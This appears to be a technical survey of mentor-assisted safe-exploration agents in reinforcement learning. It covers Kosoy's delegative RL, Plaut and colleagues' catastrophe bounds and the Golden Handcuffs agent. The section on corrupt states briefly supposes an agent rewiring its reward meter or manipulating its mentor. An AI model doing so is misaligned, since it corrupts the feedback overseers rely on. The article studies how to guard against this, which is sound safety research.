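The proof of the limit on delegations uses information gain. When the agent delegates because a planned action failed the test, hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η give the mentor more than an ε chance of taking that action, while others, also with a combined probability of at least η, give the mentor no chance of taking it. The agent therefore expects to gain information of order ηε from seeing what the mentor does. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε), as long as the agent does not discard the true hypothesis.

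In Kosoy's final delegation bound, the probability of more than K delegations is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/K. The second has the same form as the regret bound and does not depend on K, because an agent that has discarded the true hypothesis might delegate indefinitely.

### How much a rare demonstration costs

Kosoy's optimized bounds depend on ε only through the sum 1/ε + A, where A is the number of actions. The regret bound is proportional to the fourth root of this sum, and the delegation term is proportional to its 3/4 power. With three actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the sum from 13 to 1,003, a factor of about 77. This multiplies the regret bound by about 3 and the delegation term by about 26.

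When demonstrations are a hundred times rarer, the agent needs only 26 times as many delegations because, by the regret formula, the best η also rises about threefold. With a higher η, the agent gives up on improbable hypotheses sooner, so it needs fewer demonstrations but accepts about three times the risk of discarding the true one.

A longer horizon can compensate, because the regret bound also contains (1−γ)^(1/4). A horizon 77 times as long would return the bound to its previous value. The theorem requires a longer horizon for small ε anyway. The minimum horizon is proportional to the larger of 1/ε and A, so here it rises a hundredfold.

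The number of hypotheses matters even more. For the worst-case hypothesis, regret is at most C times

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1))^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

Normalized regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1. Kosoy does not calculate C. If C were 1 and recoverable errors caused no loss, the plant agent with ε at 0.05 and two hypotheses would need a horizon of more than about 1,000 hours to bring the bound below 1. With ten hypotheses, it would need about 53 million hours, or 6,000 years.

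These figures come from a worst-case bound, and a real agent may do far better. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) gives an explicit bound on the expected number of delegations. For the two-hypothesis plant with η = 0.01, this bound is about 3,700, but the agent needs only 20 on average. The bound is so high because it allows for cases in which the agent is already 99% sure of one hypothesis and learns very little from each delegation.

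The number of states does not appear explicitly in any of these bounds. The agent doesn't need to see the mentor act in a state before acting there itself, because evidence from one state can eliminate a hypothesis about all of them. But somebody has to supply a short list of hypotheses that contains the truth about both the plant and the mentor.

### Why both conditions are necessary

The delegation test treats "the mentor might do this" as proof that an action is safe. The first condition of sanity justifies this. Suppose both of the plant agent's hypotheses allow for slips, so that in each one the mentor takes the ruinous action once in 10,000 choices. Every action then has a probability above zero under both hypotheses, so the test no longer blocks anything. In the first hour, the agent has an even chance of drawing the false hypothesis, in which case it plans to vent, passes its own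 test and wrecks the plant. This makes it far more likely than the mentor to take the ruinous action. Leaving slips out of the hypotheses would not solve the problem, because a single slip could then eliminate the true hypothesis.

With the steady mentor, the second condition fails instead. If the mentor always holds under both hypotheses, it has probability zero of taking the agent's planned action, whichever hypothesis the agent draws. Every hour the agent delegates, the mentor holds, and the agent learns nothing about boosting. The plant remains intact because the first condition still holds, but both the regret bound and the delegation bound fail, since the agent loses 0.3 an hour compared with the best policy and never stops delegating.

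An agent that always delegated to the mixed mentor would also keep the plant safe, but it would earn an average of 0.615 an hour, 0.285 less than constant boosting, however long it ran. Kosoy illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, a task with a single state in which each action has its own average reward. A bandit has no traps, so even a mentor who picks actions uniformly at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/A. An agent that always delegates to that mentor gets an average reward equal to the mean across all the actions, so its loss per step never shrinks unless the actions are all equally good. The regret bound therefore requires the agent to take over most decisions, even without a separate limit on delegations.

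### Earlier versions of the condition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, announced the work in *New paper* (2019), which acknowledges that the models rest on many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. Kosoy's posts on the Alignment Forum show how the condition on the mentor developed and where Kosoy hoped to relax it.

In the first version, delegative inverse reinforcement learning, only the mentor could see the rewards. The mentor could make mistakes and give every action a nonzero probability, but the optimal action had to be the most probable, and an action's probability had to fall exponentially with the value it would lose. The rate of that fall had to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon, so a longer horizon required a much more careful mentor. If the rate were exactly t^(2/3), an action that would lose a tenth of all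 attainable value could be at most 1/22,000 as probable as the optimal action at a horizon of 1,000 steps, and at most e^(−1000) as probable at a million steps.

In 2017, Kosoy replaced this condition with a "merely sane" advisor, which meets slightly weaker forms of the two conditions above. The mentor's choice can depend on the whole history, and Kosoy required only that some nearly optimal action have probability above ε. This mentor can hold 95% of the time even when boosting is clearly better, which the earlier condition would not allow. But the agent must see the rewards for itself, and the bound on total regret over n steps worsens from order n^(2/3) to order n^(3/4). *More precise regret bound for DRL*, a 2018 post, showed explicitly how the bound depends on the mentor's probability of taking optimal actions.

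The new condition also requires a much simpler environment. The earlier result covered environments in which anything may depend on the whole history, but Kosoy found a counterexample showing that a sane mentor is not enough in that setting. In the counterexample, the agent takes actions a and b as often as it likes and then commits, after which it receives rewards in proportion to how often it chose the right action. A single wrong choice loses only about one step of reward, so a sane mentor may flip a coin between a and b each time, even though many such losses add up to a permanent one. The agent then can't learn which action is right from the mentor, and it can't learn this from the environment until it has committed, when it is too late to change anything.

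In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen suggested that even the finite result applies only where the agent can get from any state to any other, because one step of the proof discards unreachable states. That objection seems mistaken, because the proof discards only states the agent cannot reach from the start. A wrecked plant is reachable from a working one, so it stays in the model even though no action leads back.

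### Mentors and reward signals that stop being reliable

The 2017 post also covers corrupt states, in which neither the reward signal nor the mentor's advice is reliable. An agent might cause one by rewiring the meter that reports the plant's output, or by manipulating the mentor. Kosoy calls a mentor locally ε-sane if, in every uncorrupted state, the usual conditions hold, nothing the mentor might do can lead to corruption, and some nearly optimal action is certain to avoid it. All the hypotheses must also assign the same rewards in uncorrupted states. The mentor's behavior after corruption is irrelevant.

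The proof replaces all corrupt states with a single inescapable state that gives zero reward, then applies the ordinary theorem, so the regret bound keeps its (1−γ)^(1/4) rate. This state is similar to the pessimistic agent's imaginary world-model, in which rewards stop after an unprecedented event. Kosoy's version works only if the mentor's behaviour shows which actions lead to corruption.

MIRI presents the claim that the agent's mentor cannot bring about a corrupt state as a consequence of the theory, but in the post it is a premise. The theorem would not apply to a mentor who might someday rewire the meter, because that mentor would not be locally sane.

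*Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* revised the treatment of corruption in the inverse setting. Originally, the mentor had to be so averse to corruption that it acted as if the agent would do its worst afterwards. Under the revised condition, the mentor can behave arbitrarily in corrupt states, provided that reaching them requires an action the mentor would never choose. The revision also allows partial corruption, in which the mentor becomes less reliable but not useless.

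### Mentors who cannot prevent a catastrophe alone

Kosoy considered even local sanity unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe. The problem is worst when a disaster may strike at any moment unless somebody prevents it. Any delay then reduces expected long-term value, so a sane mentor would have to follow the best course of prevention without hesitation, and an agent would have little to add.

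Kosoy's next post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, relaxes the condition for this case. It divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, in which a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, in which somebody has averted it. In a dangerous state, the mentor's policy need only be sound with probability 1−δ, and with probability δ the mentor may do anything. The environment may depart from a harmless version of itself at the same rate. The sound policy must still take the right preventive action with probability above ε.

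Let τ be the expected time that the best policy needs to reach safety. If catastrophes typically strike well within the agent's horizon and prevention takes much less time than the horizon, normalized regret is of order

δ · τ^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(−3/4).

This is small only if δ is much smaller than (1−γ)^(3/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, for example, δ must be well below 1 in 1,000 even when τ is close to 1.

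In the post's example, which resembles a combination lock, somebody must enter a secret string of n binary digits and then confirm it to reach safety. Each entry or deletion has a probability δ of causing a catastrophe, and confirming the wrong string always causes one. The mentor enters and deletes digits at random, but recognizes the right string when it is complete and then confirms it with probability ε. If the string is complete but wrong, the mentor almost always deletes a digit.

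Kosoy lets δ shrink as n⁻⁵ and 1−γ as n⁻⁶. With n = 30 and the constants set to 1, each step has a 1 in 24 million chance of catastrophe. The best policy enters the string directly, at a total risk of about 1 in 800,000. The mentor alone would wander for about a billion steps before completing the string, and would almost certainly meet a catastrophe first. Although this mentor can't find a good plan, it can approve one, so an agent with a fixed number of candidate strings can enter one of them, delegate at the end and see whether the mentor confirms it.

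The agent's guaranteed risk tends to zero as n grows, while the mentor's tends to 1. But the agent's guaranteed risk falls slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, it is 0.43 at n = 30 and reaches 0.1 only at n = 10,000.

In safe states the mentor must still never lose long-term value. Kosoy defends this as fairly realistic because it requires only that the agent can rearrange the world in a way that the mentor would endorse and that leaves no catastrophe only the agent could prevent. The relaxed condition does little for a mentor who slips during ordinary work. Such a mentor could qualify only if the working plant counted as dangerous and the agent could lead it to a safe state in which the mentor never vents, but the plant in the example has no such state.

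## Local generalization and a fixed mentor policy in online learning

The pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent both keep hypotheses about how the environment works, and both proofs fail if the true environment is not among them. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs no such hypotheses. It predicts what the mentor would do, and asks when its situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already answered. But Plaut and colleagues assume more about the mentor, who must follow one fixed rule from a class that the agent knows in advance.

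The work consists of two papers by Plaut and colleagues. The conference paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, deals only with avoiding catastrophe. The journal paper, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, also covers reward. An early draft of the journal paper, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), already had its central idea, that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this setting also earns high reward.

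### Payoffs the agent never sees

Online learning is the study of programs that must perform well while still learning from inputs that arrive one at a time. In the conference paper, the agent observes an input x at each of T steps and either takes an action or queries the mentor. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. If each step lasts an hour and has a payoff of 0.9999, the probability of avoiding catastrophe for a year (8,760 steps) is 42%.

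The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues hide the payoffs because in reality people see whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. The payoffs may also change from step to step, even in response to the agent's past actions.

The mentor's policy must stay the same over time. The policy, written π, is a function that gives one action for each input, so the same input gets the same action at every step. Of the four plant mentors, the steady and alarm mentors fit this description. The mixed and slipping mentors don't, because they choose at random.

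Everything that influences the mentor's choice must be part of the input. If a human mentor smells burning and the agent's sensors do not register it, the mentor will seem to respond in two different ways to the same input. Plaut and colleagues list this requirement, full observability, among the limitations of the journal paper.

### What local generalization says

To avoid asking about every input, the agent must be able to apply an old answer to a new situation. Local generalization is the assumption that it can. Inputs are points in n-dimensional space, and there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ and at every step,

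|payoff at x of π(x) − payoff at x of π(x′)| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′).

Taking the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. In the paper's X-ray example, if a 3 mm spot is harmless enough to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and position probably is too.

Suppose the plant had a pressure gauge that reads from 0 to 1. Holding is always safe, and boosting is safe up to a pressure of 0.6. Above that, the probability that boosting wrecks the plant is half the amount by which the pressure exceeds 0.6, so it is 5% at 0.7. The mentor boosts at pressures up to 0.6 and holds above that. This mentor satisfies local generalization with L = 0.5. If the mentor boosted at 0.59 and the agent copies it by boosting at 0.61, the inequality limits the risk to 1%, and the actual risk is 0.5%.

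If boosting were certain to wreck the plant at any pressure above 0.6, no finite L would work, because nearly identical readings on either side of 0.6 would need opposite actions. The same would be true of the X-rays if the danger rose abruptly at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart, because they are not really similar. The agent does not need to know the encoding or L, only how far the current input is from the nearest relevant earlier one. This is still a lot to ask, and the journal paper compares it to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

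The inequality constrains the mentor as well as the world. Plaut and colleagues show that local generalization holds with constant 2L if the payoff of each fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance and the mentor always picks the safest action. Between x and x′, the payoffs of π(x) and π(x′) each change by at most L times the distance. At x′, π(x′) is at least as safe as π(x), so at x its payoff can be lower by at most 2L times the distance.

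The middle step fails if the mentor is not optimal. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1 everywhere and another has a payoff of 0.9 everywhere. Neither payoff depends on the input, but a mentor who picks the second action at scattered points among inputs where they pick the first still violates the inequality for every L. A suboptimal mentor can still qualify if the quality of their choices does not change abruptly between similar inputs.

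Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without local generalization, the payoff could be 1 when the agent matches the mentor and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake would be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues prove that in that case, avoiding catastrophe with rare queries is impossible, even for simple classes of mentor policies.

### Why a safe mentor is not enough

Local generalization is not sufficient either. Theorem 4.1 of the conference paper states that if an algorithm's number of queries grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret grows without limit. A corollary states that even if the mentor is perfectly safe, with a payoff of 1 on every input, the agent's worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe tends to zero as T grows.

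The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout its section. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the steepest fall that the proof's limit on L allows. Because both actions are equally safe at every edge, the safe action can switch there without violating local generalization, so an answer in one section gives no information about which action is safe in the next.

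Let q be the number of queries. If f is much larger than q, most sections never contain a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action adds a risk of L/(4f) on average. Over T steps, the regret is therefore about

(T/2) · L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

With more sections, the agent guesses more often, but each error is smaller. If f = T, total regret is only L/8, a constant. Plaut and colleagues instead set f = √(qT), which lies between q and T. Most sections still contain no query, and regret is about (L/8)·√(T/q), which grows without limit whenever q grows more slowly than T.

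For an agent that asks √T times, with L = 1, this comes to T^(1/4)/8. At T = 10,000 it is 1.25, and the survival chance is about 29%. At T = 100 million it is 12.5, and the survival chance is about 1 in 270,000. Each error in the longer run adds a risk of at most one in two million. The catastrophe results from the accumulation of tens of millions of these avoidable risks, which the agent cannot recognize.

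The inputs in this construction are random, and the payoffs stay fixed throughout the run, so the result does not rely on a hostile environment. The difficulty comes from the mentor's policy, which may switch between the two actions at 100,000 or more arbitrary places. The construction also changes with the horizon T. The theorem states that for every long horizon there is some environment in which the agent does badly, not that a single environment is bad for all of them.

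### Limiting how complicated the mentor can be

The positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Learning theory has two standard measures of simplicity for a class of policies with two actions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary, choosing inputs one at a time, can force on even the best learner.

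The class of policies that boost up to some threshold pressure and hold above it has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy holds at one pressure and boosts at a higher one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still lie, and either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones.

Plaut and colleagues let an adversary choose the inputs if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the adversary may choose a probability distribution for each input but may not concentrate it too heavily on a small region. They call such inputs σ-smooth, where a smaller σ allows more concentration.

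An appendix to the conference paper shows that thresholds on a line are learnable with fully adversarial inputs, though whether the same holds for every class with a finite VC dimension remains open. The algorithm cuts the line into short buckets, asks the mentor once in each bucket, and splits a bucket in half after using it many times. With about T^(3/4) queries, its regret is of order T^(−1/2). The adversary can still force endless mistakes, but they must fall closer and closer to the threshold, where local generalization keeps the loss from each one small.

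### How the agent decides when to ask

The general algorithm combines a predictor with a test of familiarity. At each step, the agent uses the predictor to predict the mentor's action. It then searches its memory for earlier inputs that it found unfamiliar and for which the mentor gave that same action. If there are none, or the nearest is more than a distance ε from the current input, the agent asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. The agent also asks at random steps to train the predictor.

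In the pressure example, suppose the predictor estimates the mentor's threshold as 0.62 instead of 0.6, ε is 0.02, and the mentor once answered "boost" at 0.595. At a pressure of 0.61, the predictor proposes boosting. The nearest earlier boost is 0.015 away, which is less than ε, so the agent boosts. The mentor would have held, but the inequality limits the added risk to 0.75%. If the predictor proposed boosting at 0.9, the nearest boost would be 0.305 away and the agent would ask the mentor. A bad prediction therefore either adds a small risk or triggers a query.

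The search considers only answers that match the proposed action. If the mentor had answered "hold" at 0.61, the agent would know a great deal about that pressure, but nothing that shows boosting there is safe.

The predictor in the conference paper is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The journal paper replaces this with a sequence of three reductions. A reduction turns any algorithm that solves one problem into an algorithm that solves another, with a corresponding performance bound.

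The first reduction starts from a predictor that learns the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues run it only on a random sample of about k of the T steps and show that its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times its bound for k steps. A predictor that makes at most d mistakes with full feedback therefore makes at most dT/k expected mistakes with sampled feedback.

This step assumes that the mentor's policy is in the known class, so that some candidate always agrees with the mentor. Without that assumption, the usual bounds on mistakes are of order √T, which Plaut and colleagues say is too weak for their final result. A mentor who slips at random breaks the assumption, because no deterministic policy in the class reproduces the slips.

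The second reduction adds the familiarity test, which limits the added risk to Lε per mistake, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The number of queries also remains limited. When the predictor is right but the input is unfamiliar, the agent stores a point more than ε from every stored point with the same answer, and only about (D/ε)ⁿ such points fit into an n-dimensional region of width D.

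In the other lines of work, the mentor acts whenever the agent asks. The journal paper's algorithm differs slightly. If the agent asks about a familiar input only to train its predictor, it observes the mentor's answer but still takes its own proposed action.

### The rates and the cost of dimension

The journal paper sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Up to constants and logarithms, the agent then makes on the order of T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and each adds on the order of T^(−2/(2n+2)) to the regret for avoiding catastrophe. That regret is therefore of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

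With one dimension and a horizon of 100 million steps, ε is 0.0001, and the agent asks about a million times. It makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds a risk of at most 0.0001·L. The total added risk is at most about 1% when L = 1.

In the conference paper, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In one dimension these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6), compared with T^(−1/4) and T^(3/4) in the journal paper. The journal paper's later algorithm queries the mentor less often but has a weaker regret bound.

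Both sets of rates worsen quickly as the number of dimensions rises. In the journal paper, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks are both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows the horizon needed for this quantity to fall to 1%, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Regret and share of queries | Horizon needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ steps |
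| 2 | T^(−1/6) | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | T^(−1/22) | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | T^(−1/202) | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

At one decision per second, 10⁸ steps take a little over three years and 10¹² steps take about 32,000 years. Plaut and colleagues concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The agent has to cover the whole input space with queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving it recorded examples at the start could improve the bounds considerably.

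Computation is another obstacle. The journal paper's concrete algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class. By the size estimate in the conference paper, approximating a class with VC dimension d over T steps may take (41T)^d policies. For 100 million steps, that is about 4 billion policies if d is 1 and about 10⁹⁶ if d is 10.

The regret bound falls as the horizon grows, but regret does not fall during a run. An agent designed for a longer horizon uses a smaller ε and asks for help more times in total, so it takes less total risk. Plaut and colleagues note that a standard "doubling trick" removes the need to know the horizon. The agent runs in phases, each twice as long as the last, and resets ε and k at the start of each.

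The doubling trick weakens the guarantee for catastrophe regret more than the one for ordinary regret. The following calculation is not in either paper. If the bound for a phase of length T is proportional to T^(−1/4), the bounds for phases of length T₀, 2T₀, 4T₀ and so on add up to about 6.3 times the bound for the first phase. This total stays finite however long the agent runs, and a long first phase makes it small. But it no longer tends to zero as the run continues, because later caution cannot undo the risk in the first phase.

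### Two ways to compare survival chances

In drafts of the conference paper up to early 2025, Plaut and colleagues defined catastrophe regret as the mentor's probability of surviving all T steps minus the agent's. In the published version, they use the logarithms of these probabilities instead.

When both probabilities are high, the two definitions nearly agree. If the mentor survives with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, the difference is 0.02 and the difference in logarithms is 0.0204. The definitions diverge when survival is unlikely. If the mentor survives with probability 0.01 and the agent with probability 0.0001, the difference is less than 0.01, but the difference in logarithms is 4.6 because the agent is a hundred times less likely to survive than the mentor.

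The logarithmic definition is stricter, as the published paper points out. If logarithmic regret tends to zero, so does the plain difference. The reverse is false, because the plain difference tends to zero for any agent if the mentor's own chance of survival tends to zero.

The change also explains why the impossibility theorem has two forms. When the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's survival chance tends to zero, the plain difference tends to 1, its maximum, and the logarithmic difference grows without limit.

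A logarithm requires a number above zero, so the stricter definition needs an extra assumption. In the conference paper, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's payoff never falls below some positive floor, and the bound on regret is inversely proportional to that floor. The journal paper assumes the floor for every action, not just the mentor's, but only for the logarithmic bound. The journal paper also bounds a third quantity, the sum of the differences in payoff at each step, and this bound doesn't require a floor.

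The premise rules out only a mentor who is certain to cause a catastrophe on some input. For high-stakes applications, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, with a floor close to 1. If no such mentor exists, they write, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether." The theorem does not depend on this recommendation, but it guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, so without a safe mentor it does not show that the agent is safe.

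Both definitions also evaluate the mentor on the inputs the agent actually encounters. If the agent has steered itself into a position where even the mentor would probably fail, the comparison starts from that position and does not penalize the agent for getting there. The journal paper's result about reward does account for how the agent got there.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

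The third reduction concerns Markov decision processes in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The state space may be infinite, whereas Kosoy's is finite. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would earn by acting alone from the same starting state, minus the agent's total reward. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven therefore has regret T − 1.

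Plaut and colleagues show that, for the same algorithm, if summed catastrophe regret is at most R, reward regret is at most (T+1)·R. When R is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), reward regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average reward regret per step tends to zero as T grows.

The general proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. Its behaviour is the same whatever the payoffs are, so one run satisfies the catastrophe bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that encode the probabilities of reaching particular states, and use them to show that the agent's states are distributed almost like the mentor's. They then split the regret into the loss from being in worse states and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent is in.

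For this algorithm, a shorter argument, not taken from the paper, gives a bound of the same order. If the mentor and the agent start from the same state and face the same random draws, their runs stay identical as long as the agent takes the mentor's action. When the agent makes a mistake, local generalization implies that the runs separate with probability at most Lε. If the agent makes M mistakes on average, the probability that the runs ever separate is at most M·L·ε, and separation reduces the agent's reward by at most T. The mistakes themselves reduce it by at most another M.

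In the one-dimensional example with 100 million steps and L = 1, there are about 100 mistakes and ε is 0.0001. The runs separate with a probability of at most 1%, so the expected loss is at most about a million out of a possible 100 million.

### A stronger condition on the mentor

The reward theorem needs a different form of local generalization. If the agent takes the mentor's action for a similar state, the probabilities of all possible next states must be almost the same as if it had taken the mentor's action for its own state. In the catastrophe model, only the risk had to be almost the same.

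The papers do not discuss how much this adds, but it can add a lot. Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle, and the mentor passes on the left if the vehicle is left of centre and on the right otherwise. At the centre line both choices are equally safe, so the mentor satisfies the condition in the catastrophe model. But the mentor's actions at two positions a millimetre apart, on either side of the line, take the vehicle to different places. If positions can be arbitrarily close together, no finite L is large enough.

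The reward theorem therefore covers a mentor who switches between actions only where both actions have nearly the same effect, or where the encoding leaves a gap between the two situations. Many sensible human policies don't meet this condition. The proof requires it to keep the agent's path close to the mentor's. An agent that passed the obstacle on the opposite side from the mentor might earn just as much, but this proof could not show it.

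The mentor does not have to be optimal for either risk or reward. But Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent aims only to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better than a suboptimal mentor.

Their model also fixes the mentor's policy before the first step. The adversary may choose any policy in the class, but after that the mentor "simply reports" what the policy prescribes. The limitations they list at the end of the journal paper concern computation, dimension, the measurement of distance, observability and the need to know the policy class. None concerns a mentor whose answers are unreliable or change over time.

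They do note that a mentor may be unavailable, a case that *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies in a simpler setting. At each step the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a task policy it already has. Committing can bring a limited gain or an unlimited loss, and similar inputs give similar rewards. The agent commits only within a trusted region, and only where its evidence does not already show that committing is harmful. When the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, its regret is sublinear. The option to abstain replaces the mentor, so the method needs an action known to be harmless on every input. Holding would qualify in the plant with the pressure gauge, but a driver in the middle of a motorway has no such action.

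## Several mentors and repeated events: the Golden Handcuffs agent

Each agent so far has learned from a single mentor. The Golden Handcuffs agent of Ebtekar and Cohen can have several, who may be human operators or already trusted AI policies. Its setting is as general as that of Cohen and Hutter's agent. The agent has hypotheses about its environment but none about its mentors, so a mentor's policy need not belong to any class that the agent knows. The proofs assume that each mentor follows a fixed policy, which may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far.

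### A loss that exists only in the agent's hypotheses

The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, and an environment whose program has k bits gets a weight of 2^(−k). True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the hypothetical environments can also give a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer picks. The agent follows the plan with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all its hypotheses. Ebtekar and Cohen call this plan the optimizing policy.

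Suppose L is 999 and the plant agent is certain that holding gives a reward of 0.6 an hour. It believes that boosting gives 0.9, except that with probability p the first boost brings a permanent reward of −999 an hour. Boosting then has the higher expected value only if p is below 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the agent would boost at any p below one third. Even a wrecked plant actually gives a reward of 0.05, so the −999 reward never occurs. Its only purpose is to make the agent avoid actions whose results it cannot predict confidently.

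The designer could get the same effect by compressing the true rewards into the range from 0.999 to 1 while the agent still considers anything from 0 to 1 possible. Either way, an agent that has learned to expect high rewards has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose, which explains the name "Golden Handcuffs".

### Two ways a mentor takes control

Whenever no mentor is acting, the agent calculates the expected value of its best plan. If this is −1 or less, one of the mentors, no matter which, chooses the next action, and the agent then checks again. When L is 999, this safety trigger always fires if the agent assigns a probability of at least 0.002 to a permanent reward of −999, however good the other possible outcomes are.

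The agent also lets mentors act at random times so that it can learn from them. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it draws one mentor according to weights the designer has set. That mentor then acts for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. These stints must be about as long as the agent's discount horizon, because a mentor's plan may yield reward only at the end.

The formulas imply a heavy workload for mentors at first. With γ at 0.99, a stint at step one million lasts about 230 steps and starts with probability 0.01, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. By step 10¹², stints last about 460 steps and start with probability 0.0001, so mentors' share of the time is about 4%, and it slowly tends to zero.

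### Matching the best mentor

The capability theorem compares the agent with its mentors at every step, by the discounted reward that each would earn in the true environment from the agent's current position. The agent may do at least ε worse than the best mentor on some of the first T steps, but for any small ε, the expected number of such steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The comparison includes only mentors with a weight of at least ε/log T. This threshold falls as T grows, so every mentor with a positive weight is eventually included. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the result as sublinear regret.

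The exponent reflects a compromise between exploring and learning. If stints start with probability η at each step, the agent's loss from them is of order ηT over T steps. But with a smaller η, the agent sees each mentor less often, and the total squared error in its forecasts of what a mentor would achieve can be of order 1/η². With η at T^(−1/3), both quantities are of order T^(2/3).

The theorem does not require a competent mentor. But like Cohen and Hutter's Corollary 6, it measures regret only from the agent's current position, so this regret is more lenient than the kind Plaut and colleagues bound.

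The constants are also large. The theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one term of that bound is

4(L+2)² · ln(1/w_μ) · T^(2/3) / ε²,

where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment and ε is now the smallest mentor weight in the comparison. A squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until this term is smaller than T. With L at 999, two equally weighted mentors and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that takes about 10³⁰ steps. A real agent might learn much sooner, but the theorem does not show it.

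### Why safety hand-overs run out

Random stints continue forever, at a falling rate. The safety trigger behaves differently. If true rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which it fires, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w_μ).

For the same plant with γ at 0.99, this is about 69 million steps, or a little over two years at one step per second. The bound is proportional to L.

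No reward is lower than −L, so the agent's expected value can fall to −1 only if the agent gives negative or missing rewards a combined probability of at least 1/L, with nearer rewards counting for more. When a predicted loss doesn't occur, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. The hypothesis that matches the true environment never predicts a loss and starts with weight w_μ, which limits how long the agent can keep expecting one. Added up over the agent's lifetime, these probabilities come to at most ln(1/w_μ)/(1−γ) on average. Each safety hand-over adds at least 1/L to that total, which gives the bound.

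### How the agent distinguishes a new moment from an old one

The safety theorem needs a measure of how novel a moment is. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced in *Universal probability-free prediction* for a theory in which data refute laws of nature. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains it with directions for leaving a long road. "Nth exit" takes about log N bits to say. "The first exit after the first bridge" is short even if the bridge is far away. "The last exit before the bridge" is not a valid instruction, because the driver cannot tell which exit that is until after passing it.

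The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly there, without looking ahead. The first time anyone vents the plant has low stopping complexity, because "halt when someone vents" is a short program. An ordinary hour in the plant's third year usually has high stopping complexity, because little except its number distinguishes it.

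A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts at that moment. It is high when a short program halts then. By the safety theorem, the safety trigger fires if the stopping probability is at least c/(L+1), where c is a fixed number, and the optimizing policy never takes an action that would raise the stopping probability to that level.

To prove this, Ebtekar and Cohen combine programs. For any environment program and any stopping program, the prior also includes an environment that behaves like the first until the second halts, and then gives a reward of −L forever. Joining the two takes a fixed number of extra bits, so the agent assigns a permanent loss at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability. A large enough L then makes the expected value −1 or less.

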